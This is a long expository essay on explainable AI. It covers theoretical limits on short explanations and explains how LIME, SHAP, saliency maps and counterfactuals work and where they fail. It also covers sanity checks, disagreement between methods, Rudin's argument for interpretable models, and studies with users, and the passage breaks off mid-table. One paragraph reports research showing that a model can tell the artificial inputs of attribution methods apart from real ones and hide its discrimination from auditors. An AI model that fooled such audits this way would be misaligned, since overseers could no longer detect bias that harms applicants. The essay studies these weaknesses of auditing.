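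The proof is that if g agreed with f on every input, the program for g would also be a program for f, so the shortest program for f could be no longer than the one for g. The shortest perfect explanation therefore has exactly K(f) bits. Unlike the count, this result also holds for trained models. But it guarantees only that a shorter explanation is wrong on at least one input, which might be an application that nobody will ever submit. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so even the bank's developer may be unable to say how short an exact description of his network could be.

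Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can follow and negligible error. This is correct if "negligible" means that the explanation is never wrong on any input. A regulator who could accept one wrong answer in a billion applications would need a theorem that limits how *often* a short explanation is wrong. The theorem about a single error does not provide such a limit for trained models in general.

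Kolmogorov complexity is also an imperfect measure of how hard something is to understand. A short program could in principle play perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end. By Rao's definitions, that program is a short and exact explanation of perfect play, but a grandmaster who read it would still not know why a given move was best. The length limit is therefore only one obstacle to understanding.

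Some of Rao's other results are more encouraging. If a model's score changes smoothly with its inputs, we can divide each input's range into slices and record one score for each combination of slices. With ten slices each, three inputs need 1,000 entries and a hundred inputs need 10¹⁰⁰. Real data often vary in far fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests, because inputs such as income, rent and savings tend to rise together. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a surface with only ten. Ten slices per dimension would then need ten billion entries, which is far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ but still hardly readable. This construction gives an upper limit on the length of the description, and a particular model may have a much shorter one.

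Explaining one decision can be easier than explaining the whole model. In the points table, each extra thousand of income adds 2 points. For applicants who differ from the refused woman only in income, and by no more than 5,000, the short statement "your score is about 330" is right to within 10 points. It would be badly wrong for someone who earns 200,000.

### Barceló's theorems on computing an explanation

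A short explanation may still be hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer particular questions about their decisions. One is the refused applicant's question: what is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision? In the paper's notation, M is a model with yes/no inputs, x is an application, and d(x, y) is the number of answers on which x and y differ. The problem is to decide, for a given k, whether some application y has d(x, y) ≤ k and M(y) ≠ M(x).

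A computer can solve this quickly for a model that adds up points. It ranks the answers by how far changing each one would push the score towards the other decision, then changes the top k. Barceló and colleagues prove that for such linear models, and for decision trees, the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For neural networks, they prove that the problem is NP-complete. It therefore belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. Answers interact in a neural network, so a program may have to try changing them in combination, and a form with a hundred questions has about 75 million sets of five answers.

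They also study sufficient reasons. A sufficient reason is a set of answers that settles the decision whatever the other answers are. In their example, a journal's automatic system rejects any paper that has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its other features. In Yampolskiy's mortgage example, if two of the hundred facts would settle the refusal whatever the other 98 were, an explanation that mentions only those two would be short and exactly true. But there may be no such pair. With a random rule on ten questions, settling the decision usually takes seven or eight of the answers.

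The applicant can check some of these explanations more easily than others. If the bank tells her that changing two answers would have got her the loan, she can ask it to run the model once with those changes. If the bank says that two of her answers decided the result whatever the other 98 were, the obvious test is to try all 2⁹⁸ combinations of the others. Barceló and colleagues prove that checking this second kind of explanation, a sufficient reason, is easy for linear models and trees. For neural networks, it is among the hardest problems in a class called coNP, and nobody knows a method for these that is always fast.

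Whether a linear model or a tree is easier to analyze depends on the question. Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier in a linear model, but counting the ways of completing a half-filled form that would lead to acceptance is easier in a tree. For networks whose parameters have a limited number of digits, finding the smallest change is harder with 36 layers than with six, assuming a conjecture about the relative difficulty of certain problems is true.

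All these results concern the worst case, so a program might answer the question quickly for the networks that banks use. Barceló and colleagues also say that their notion of interpretability isn't definitive, and other researchers usually define the term in relation to people. A points table with ten thousand questions would count as interpretable by their measure, although nobody could keep it in mind. *Hard to Explain* (2024) later extended this kind of analysis to explanations that consider only realistic inputs, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) extended it to models that add up a separate contribution from each input.

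### Understanding for a purpose

Yampolskiy's standard is that people completely understand a fully accurate explanation. Few people meet that standard for anything they use, and a small part of the truth about a model is enough for many purposes.

Even a random rule allows some useful explanations. Suppose the bank decided by a random table of the 1,024 possible applications. Each application has ten others that differ from it in one answer, and the chance that all ten get the same decision as it does is 1 in 1,024. So the bank could tell almost every refused applicant, briefly and truthfully, that a different answer to one question would have got her the loan. She still wouldn't understand the table as a whole, which has no short explanation, but if she can change that answer, she would know what to do before applying again.

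This reply is weakest where the purpose concerns every possible input. A safety engineer may need to know that a system will never do a certain thing, even in situations nobody has imagined. Explanations of individual decisions can't establish that, and an approximation that is right 99% of the time might fail in the case she fears. But she only needs to establish that one property, which doesn't take a complete explanation of the system. In the points table, anyone can see that a higher income never lowers a score, because income has a positive number in front of it. For a neural network she would need a proof, and the results on sufficient reasons suggest that such proofs can be very hard to find.

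### Levels, groups and tools

People also understand complicated things by ignoring most of their parts. Sarkar points out that physicists model many aspects of a moving fluid with the Navier–Stokes equations, which ignore the particles that make up the fluid. A complete list of the particles' positions would be more accurate but much less useful to an engineer designing a pipe. Similarly, a software engineer can use a function that multiplies numbers without knowing how a colleague wrote it.

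A trained network is less certain to have such levels. The equations for fluids work because the average behaviour of many particles is regular even though each particle's path is not. Software has levels because engineers design it in modules. Nobody designs a trained network's internal arrangement that way, so researchers have to find out by experiment whether it has parts they can describe without following every parameter.

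Yampolskiy's thesis of incomprehensibility is about what any individual human can understand, but a group can divide the work. In the ten-question illustration, three people could each learn a third of the table, well under 500 bits, and together predict every decision exactly. But dividing the work only raises the limit on how long an explanation can be. A thousand people with 500 bits each could hold 500,000 bits, far fewer than the billion entries needed for thirty questions.

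Some training datasets are too large for even a big group of people to examine in full. Sarkar calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to spend 30 seconds on each of the 14 million images in ImageNet, a widely used dataset. Reading the text used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take a thousand people nearly four years. Many researchers built models on ImageNet without noticing that it labelled photographs of real people with racist and other offensive terms. But researchers who looked for such labels found them, so a group with a definite question can learn something important about a dataset without examining all of it.

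Computers can search and check far more than people can, but Yampolskiy doubts that an AI helper would solve the problem. He argues that an explanation one AI gives another would be either inaccurate or tied to the way the particular system encodes information. This objection is fair if the aim is for a person to understand the whole model, but it doesn't apply to a helper that finds one claim a person can check, as GPT-6 Astra did when it located the extra derivative for Bastounis and colleagues.

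### Learning from a model that nobody can read

The philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the thing it models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2019), she argues that scientists can learn about the world from a model whose workings they don't fully know. She thinks the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing they are studying.

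Sullivan's simplest example is a model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coin stand on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square, and the process repeats until no coin has to move. The board ends up segregated, although a coin stays put as long as at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. Sullivan observes that people can learn from the model without following a particular coin or knowing which programming language a computer version uses. The model shows how segregation *could* arise from mild preferences. It doesn't show that real cities became segregated this way, and studying the coins further wouldn't show it either. That required evidence about where people move and why. Researchers began to collect this evidence only years later, and it gave the idea limited support.

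Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the records of about 700,000 patients. They tested its predictions for 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, on about 76,000 patients, and it improved accuracy by 15%. Joel Dudley, who helped develop it, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". According to Sullivan, the network still shows that a single model can predict many different diseases from past records. It doesn't explain why a particular patient develops a disease, which she attributes mainly to missing medical evidence about the patterns in the records, and less to the hidden parameters. She accepts that understanding would be very limited if people knew only a system's inputs and outputs. But she thinks developers know more than that about neural networks,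 because they choose the training method and can test roughly which features a model relies on.

Sullivan's argument works well for Schelling's model, where everyone could see the proposed cause and test it. With Deep Patient it is harder to know what to test. A doctor can't collect evidence about a pattern that nobody can state, so some understanding of the model may have to come before the evidence she wants. The argument is also little help to the woman refused a loan. She wants to know why the bank's network refused her, not to learn about borrowers in general, so she needs to understand the model itself.

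Sullivan has since qualified her position. In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), she argues that when a mistake would do more harm, scientists need both stronger evidence for the link and more transparency about the model. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, she compares the machine-learning models used in science to toy models, which deliberately leave out or distort most of reality. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) discusses this comparison and considers machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe regularities without describing what produces them. Philosophers have not settled which account is right.

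### Whether explanation has to win the race

Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft and Cambridge, thinks that explanations may never keep up with the growing complexity of AI systems. He argues that an explanation translates a decision into the user's language and compresses it. Studies have found that too much information overwhelms users, so there is a limit to how much an explanation can include. As models gain parameters, explanations must therefore leave out a larger share of what happened inside the model.

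This holds for explanations of everything a model computed, but an explanation that leaves out a larger share of the computation is not necessarily worse. "You were denied the loan because you missed a payment" is the same length whether the model has four parameters or a billion, though it may be much harder to check for the larger model. The number of parameters can also overstate how much there is to explain, if many of them are surplus.

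Sarkar thinks that losing the race matters less than it seems. People used incorrect models successfully for centuries, as when astronomers who believed that the planets moved around the Earth predicted their positions accurately. Most AI does fairly mundane work, and he cites interviews and diary studies in which users of recommendation and search-completion tools rarely wanted explanations. A writer using a spelling corrector can see its mistakes and fix them without knowing how it works. People also accept short explanations from one another, such as that a cancelled bus made someone late, without asking for a full account of the other person's mind.

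Sarkar's conclusion depends on people being able to find errors without understanding the system, as they can in these examples. The astronomer could watch the sky, and the writer can read the corrected page. The refused applicant can't check the bank's decision this way, because she never sees what would have happened if it had lent to her. Sarkar does say that explanation is essential where errors have serious consequences, and he warns that the same large model may do both trivial and dangerous work. He also expects customers to choose a cheaper or better-performing model over one that is easier to explain.

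### What the limit excludes

Almost all the rules one could write down have no explanation that is complete, exact and short. The theorems rule out an exact explanation of a trained model that is shorter than the model's shortest description, but nobody can generally determine how long that description is. Yampolskiy may be right that a future system will make decisions no person could ever fully understand, but neither proofs about sequences and numbers nor the present size of neural networks establishes this.

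People can still have an exact answer to a narrow question, a long explanation that a group shares, or a short approximation of the whole model. The approximation needs the most care, because its average accuracy doesn't show where its errors fall. If 1% of a bank's applicants are self-employed, the approximation could be right for 99% of all applicants and wrong for every self-employed one.

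## How do explanation methods work, and do they describe the model correctly?

Most popular post-hoc methods explain one output at a time rather than approximate the whole model. Local surrogate models, Shapley values and saliency maps are forms of feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a share of the output. Counterfactual explanations instead describe a change to the input that would have led to a different output.

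### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model, called a surrogate, to the behaviour of a complicated model around one input. The user needs to be able to run the complicated model but doesn't need its parameters.

To explain why a model put a document into a category, LIME makes thousands of copies of the document with random words deleted. It runs the model on every copy and gives more weight to the copies closest to the original. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, using only a small number of words. The user sees a bar chart of which of those words count towards the category and which count against it. For an image, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

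In symbols, f is the complicated model, x is the document, and LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of words it still contains. L is the sum of the surrogate's squared errors on the copies, each weighted by πₓ(z), which shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Ω(g) penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if the surrogate uses no more than a chosen number of words, and to infinity otherwise.

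LIME's developers tried it on a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into Christianity and atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of the messages held back for testing, but LIME's charts gave much of the weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The explanation was useful here even if it was inexact, because anyone could confirm the fault by counting words in the data.

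Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases where LIME fails. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no choice of patches can show this, because the tint covers the whole image. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no weighted sum can describe it faithfully, although the surrogate's errors on the altered copies of the input can help detect this.

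Someone also has to decide how wide the neighbourhood is. Suppose the bank's network adds 2 points for each thousand of income up to 35,000 and nothing after that. For the refused applicant, who earns 30,000, a narrow neighbourhood would give income a weight of 2, and a wide one would give it much less. Each figure is right for its own neighbourhood, but her chart would show only one of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies add more uncertainty, because a second run draws different copies and can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues had considered their method fairly robust to this variation.

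### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets the change in the prediction that occurs when it joins. Since that change can depend on which features joined earlier, SHAP averages it over every possible order. If F is the set of all features and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, the share of feature i is

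φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The user sees a chart of the shares, which add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive shares with three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. But exact Shapley values take a great deal of computation, since twenty features already form about a million sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing them exactly is NP-hard, so in practice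 programs estimate the shares.

Even exact shares leave out something an applicant would want to know. Suppose that two factors, a large credit-card debt (A) and an overdraft (B), together raise a model's estimate of the risk of default from 10% to 70%. Two models might reach that figure in different ways:

| Factors present | Risk in model 1 | Risk in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
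| A only | 30% | 45% |
| B only | 20% | 35% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |

In model 1, A adds 20 percentage points if it comes first (from 10 to 30) and 50 if it comes second (from 20 to 70), so its share is the average, 35. B adds 10 or 40, so its share is 25. In model 2, A adds 35 and B adds 25 in either order. An applicant with both factors would get the same explanation from both models, 35 points for the card debt and 25 for the overdraft.

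If she paid off the card, her risk would be 20% in model 1 and 35% in model 2. If she cleared the overdraft instead, it would be 30% in model 1 and 45% in model 2. A bank that lends at a risk of 30% or less should therefore tell her to clear either debt if it uses model 1, and both if it uses model 2. Averaging over the orders is arithmetically correct, but it hides that in model 1 the two debts together add much more risk than the sum of what each adds alone.

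The shares also depend on whom we compare the applicant with. In the loan example, the points table gave the refused woman 330 points. For a table like this, if the features are independent, each feature's share is its parameter multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant earns 45,000, has spent five years in the job and has missed 0.25 payments, which gives a score of 405. The woman's shares are then −30 for income, −15 for years in the job and −30 for the missed payment. If we compare her only with applicants from her own town, whose average income is 28,000 but whose other averages are the same, her income gets a share of +4. Changing only the comparison group turns her income from one of her two biggest problems into a slight advantage.

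Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP programs have to supply a value. A common shortcut is to insert values from other people's records as if the features were independent. This can create an applicant with a very low income and a very large mortgage, and the explanation then partly reflects how the model treats unrealistic combinations of values.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that marks the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented an early version. The method computes the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how fast the network's score S for one class, such as "dog", would change if each pixel of the image x changed slightly. It then shows the pixels with the largest values as bright spots.

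For the points table, the gradient is simply the list of parameters (2, 5 and −40), whoever is applying. In a neural network it varies from one image to another and can be misleading. Once the network is almost certain that it has a dog, small changes to the dog's face may barely move the score, so the gradient there can be close to zero even though the face settled the matter. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the gradients along a path from a blank image x̄ to the real one:

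IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

Among other variants, SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image, guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network, and GradCAM computes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such maps do not show how the network uses the parts of the image they highlight. In her example, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct class, and a reader who saw only the husky map might conclude that the network recognises huskies by their faces.

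### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who is told, "You were denied a loan because your annual income was £30,000," and that they would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. To produce such an explanation, a program searches for an input that is as close as possible to the real one but leads to a different decision. The explanation takes only a sentence or two, and the applicant doesn't need to know how the model works to understand it.

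This would have distinguished the two models in the Shapley example, because it reports what happens when a particular debt disappears.

But "as close as possible" needs a definition. The refused woman is 20 points short of the 350 she needs. Under the points table, she could make up the difference with 10,000 more income, four more years in the job or one fewer missed payment, and arithmetic can't settle which change is smallest. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

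Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, lists the usual criteria for a good counterfactual. It should change few features, change them only a little, leave fixed facts such as age unchanged, and describe a realistic person. These criteria can conflict, and even very similar methods produce quite different counterfactuals. Stefanowski's group runs several methods and discards a counterfactual if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. It then picks the remaining one that is closest to an ideal.

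A counterfactual describes only the model, so it can leave out how changing one fact about a person changes others. If the refused woman earns 10,000 more by changing employers, she also loses her two years in the job. Her new score would be 300 + 80 + 0 − 40 = 340, and the bank would refuse her again. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest calculating such changes together, for example a rise in income with a change of career.

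### Checking saliency maps against random networks

A convincing saliency map may have little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the map at each stage. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised the labels, so it can do no better than guess on new images. A map that stays the same in either test can't be showing what the original network learned.

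Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, but guided backpropagation and a method that combines it with GradCAM failed because their maps did not change however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. They also found that these maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, its maps of a bird photograph still showed the bird's outline, so a person looking at them could easily have believed that they still explained the network. But the maps also record whether each pixel counts for or against the class, and when the researchers included those signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately.

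*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. It used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, and guided backpropagation then passed. This is probably because a good map and an edge detector both have to highlight the main object when a photograph contains only one, whereas a map that traces every outline in a two-object image is visibly wrong because it also highlights the irrelevant object.

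Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence, because it shows only that a map depends on the model's parameters, not that it depends on them in the right way. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the test to an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and reported that randomising the parameters greatly changed the maps.

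### Disagreement between methods

A data scientist who doubts one explanation can run a second method, but the two may disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who used explanation methods in their work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The methods named different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal, one in which the applicant's bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and another in which it counted against it.

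Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on models trained on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The dataset described each defendant by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, ten of the fifteen pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. The methods agreed more about which features belonged in the top five, but some agreement was unavoidable because any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.

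For a model that classified news articles, with each word as a feature, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top eleven words. Results for images depended on the unit of comparison. LIME and SHAP ranked patches of an image in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

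Two methods can disagree and both be correct. In the points table, the gradient ranks a year in the job (5 points) above a thousand of income (2 points). SHAP, comparing the refused woman with the average applicant, ranks her income (−30) above her years in the job (−15). The rankings differ because the gradient gives the effect of one more unit, while SHAP gives the effect of her distance from the average. If the bank recorded income in tens of thousands, the gradient would also rank income first.

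A data scientist can settle such a disagreement only by deciding which quantity matters. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked with these methods. 86% of the responses indicated that they used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) suggests considering the audience first. It matches gradients and surrogates mainly to developers and auditors, and counterfactuals to auditors, people who act on a model's outputs and people affected by its decisions.

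People can also deliberately design models to produce misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues, cited by Krishna and colleagues, showed that LIME and SHAP attributions can hide a model's bias. Both methods run the model on artificial inputs, so a model that treats those inputs differently from real applications can discriminate against applicants while its attributions look harmless. An auditor who sees only the attributions might approve the model.

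### Calls for better foundations

In 2025, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues reported in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* that there was still no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. In July 2026, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues argued in *Position* that researchers should work on definitions and tests before producing more methods.

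Researchers used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 11% included a study with users. These figures are approximate because the researchers agreed with only 88% of the language model's answers in a small sample they checked.

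Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Twenty-four had used feature attribution, and between them they named 16 techniques. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29% because rigorous research supported it. Nearly a quarter had assumed the explanations were faithful to the model or had not checked. Even so, about three-quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately. People who liked the methods may have been more willing to respond, and their paper cites earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

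One objection to their proposal is that deep learning also developed by trial and error, with theory following later. They reply that deep-learning researchers could see their models' accuracy improving, whereas explanation research has no comparable sign of progress. This reply is persuasive for methods that end with a picture or a chart, but less so for explanations that lead to a repair, because the repair can be tested.

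Stefanowski describes such a case, in which his group studied image classifiers trained on photographs of faces. In the photographs, wearing a necktie was strongly correlated with gender. The classifiers kept labelling people in neckties as not smiling, and saliency maps highlighted the neckties. The researchers then used several methods to remove the unwanted concept from the networks without retraining them from scratch. Most of the methods shifted the maps away from the neckties and improved some standard measures of fairness between groups. The improved fairness scores are more convincing than the changes in the maps because they don't depend on how someone interprets a map.

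### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models whenever the stakes are high. Her first argument is that a surrogate can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, we could use the surrogate and discard the original. An applicant can't tell whether the surrogate is wrong about her case. This argument is strongest against surrogates. A counterfactual isn't meant to reproduce the model, and it can be exactly right about the effect of one change.

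Rudin also argues that a surrogate may predict the model's outputs well while using different features. She thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data, and COMPAS doesn't appear to be linear. So the linear model could have given weight to race even if COMPAS never used it directly. COMPAS could still score racial groups differently, but the linear model can't show why.

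Many researchers assume that readable models make worse predictions, which would be a drawback of her proposal. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme included a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart has no numbers on its axes and isn't based on any data.

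Her best-known counterexample is a set of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype each factor 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

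A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of cases. The search is hard in principle, but CORELS finished it in under a minute on the Broward County data.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks that people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that three public rules can match a secret score, but not that they can match the best machine-learning model. Rudin does report that standard machine-learning tools are about as accurate as interpretable ones at predicting reoffending. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the accuracy of different algorithms on the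 same fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Her team found mistakes in the data partly because they could read the models, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

Interpretable models compete best on tabular data like this, where each column means something and specialists can improve the columns. Even there, Rudin claims only that accuracy often doesn't differ significantly, and a difference of one percentage point would affect 10,000 decisions for a bank with a million applicants. For images, she accepts that deep learning brought large gains in accuracy and argues that researchers can build some interpretability into the networks. Rudin also co-wrote the July 2026 position paper, which says that many modern models, including large language models, have no known form interpretable by design. Post-hoc methods are often the only ones available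 for those models.

Rudin admits that interpretable models take more expertise to build and that a company can't easily charge for each use of three published rules. She suggests forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. That seems the better place to start, because it would produce the evidence needed to settle the dispute for each use.

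### Measuring faithfulness

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers would ideally compare it with the correct explanation. They can do this if they build a model whose important features they already know. Nobody has the correct explanation for a model in ordinary use, so researchers rely on indirect measures.

One measure, often called fidelity, is how often a surrogate gives the same output as the model. Researchers can also remove or alter the features an explanation ranks highest and record how far the model's output moves, or remove those features from the training data, retrain the model and measure the loss of accuracy. They can also use Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests. Researchers also measure stability, or whether similar inputs get similar explanations.

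These measures can disagree even in a simple case. Suppose that the bank's network uses income and ignores rent, and that in the bank's records rent almost always rises with income. A surrogate that uses only rent would predict the network's decisions very well, so it would score high on fidelity even though it uses the wrong feature. If the bank's developer changes the income or the rent on an application and runs the network again, the network's score changes only when income does, so this test correctly identifies income. But if he removes income from the records and trains a new network, it can learn to use rent instead and lose almost no accuracy, so this third test would suggest that income hardly mattered.

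Each test worked correctly. The first compares outputs, the second examines what this network computes, and the third measures how much information the other features contain. The second comes closest to measuring faithfulness. However, an application with a high income and a very low rent may be unlike any in the training records, so the network's response to it may not show how it treats real applicants.

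Published results contain similar conflicts. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that methods such as guided backpropagation perform very well on other measures but fail the randomisation tests. Stefanowski describes experiments by Guidotti in which methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights, and concludes that a focus on high fidelity can mislead. Stability is an even weaker guide to correctness, because an explanation that was the same for every applicant would score perfectly. A correct explanation can also score badly if the model treats two similar applicants very differently.

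Moshkovitz and colleagues think no single test captures every aspect of faithfulness. They recommend choosing a task first and then checking whether a measure predicts how well people do the task using the explanations. For the bank's developer, the task might be finding faults a colleague has planted in the network. If explanations with higher fidelity didn't help him find more faults, the bank would have little reason to choose its methods by fidelity.

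## Do explanations help people understand a model?

Researchers can test in several ways whether explanations have helped someone understand a model. Suppose the bank's developer has studied explanations of a hundred decisions by the loan network. A researcher could ask him to predict how the network will decide new applications, a test called forward simulation. She could ask him to state the rule he thinks the network follows, or give him a batch of decisions and ask which are mistakes. She could also ask him to rate how strongly he agrees that he understands the network.

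All of these tests can mislead. If the network refuses 90% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 90% of the time, so a forward simulation score means little until we compare it with that guess. The explanation may also give the answer away, because a person who sees the SHAP chart for a new application can work out the score by adding the shares to the average. Someone may know a rule but struggle to put it into words, and a person who spots a bad loan may know a lot about lending and nothing about the network. Self-report measures how people feel rather than what they can do.

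The computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues describe in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations for real tasks, as when loan officers decide actual applications. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task, often one that needs no special knowledge. In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program scores the explanations with a measure such as fidelity, and no people take part. This last level is the cheapest and by far the most common, but it can't show whether the explanations help anyone understand the model.

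### How often researchers test people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large research database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. A keyword filter reduced these to 253 that seemed to involve people. After reading those, they excluded 16 as off topic and confirmed that 128 of the other 237, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included some kind of human study.

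The true share is almost certainly higher. The filter searched only titles and abstracts for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. The abstract of Baer and colleagues' paper describes "a user study" with 200 people but contains none of the required phrases, so the filter would have missed it. The 18,254 papers also included any whose abstract used a phrase such as "transparent AI", and many of these may not have proposed an explanation method that needed testing.

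Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search missed nine studies out of ten, the share would still be only 7%. At the leading AI conferences, between a tenth and a fifth of papers on explainability seem to test explanations on people. Suh and colleagues cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from these conferences, in which one paper in five evaluated its method with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a figure of 11% for more recent conference papers.

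### An experiment with explanations of known correctness

Researchers usually assume that more correct explanations help people understand a model better. Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real model, so Baer and colleagues tested this assumption with an invented AI whose rule they knew.

The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree and showed them curves that the AI supposedly sorted into class A and class B. Each curve was a random line of 200 points to which they had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), 30 points wide, at a random place. The random line had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to spot by eye. A coloured heatmap, made to look like the output of a feature-attribution method, marked its location but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to look at the curve there and work out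 the rule.

For one group, the highlighted region matched the part of the curve that determined the class. For the other groups, the researchers shifted the region sideways so that it covered only 85%, 70% or 55% of that part. Participants first made 20 practice predictions and were told the AI's answer after each one. They then made 20 more without feedback and described the pattern they thought the AI used.

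| Correctness of the explanations | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.690 | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 0.625 | 17 of 51 |
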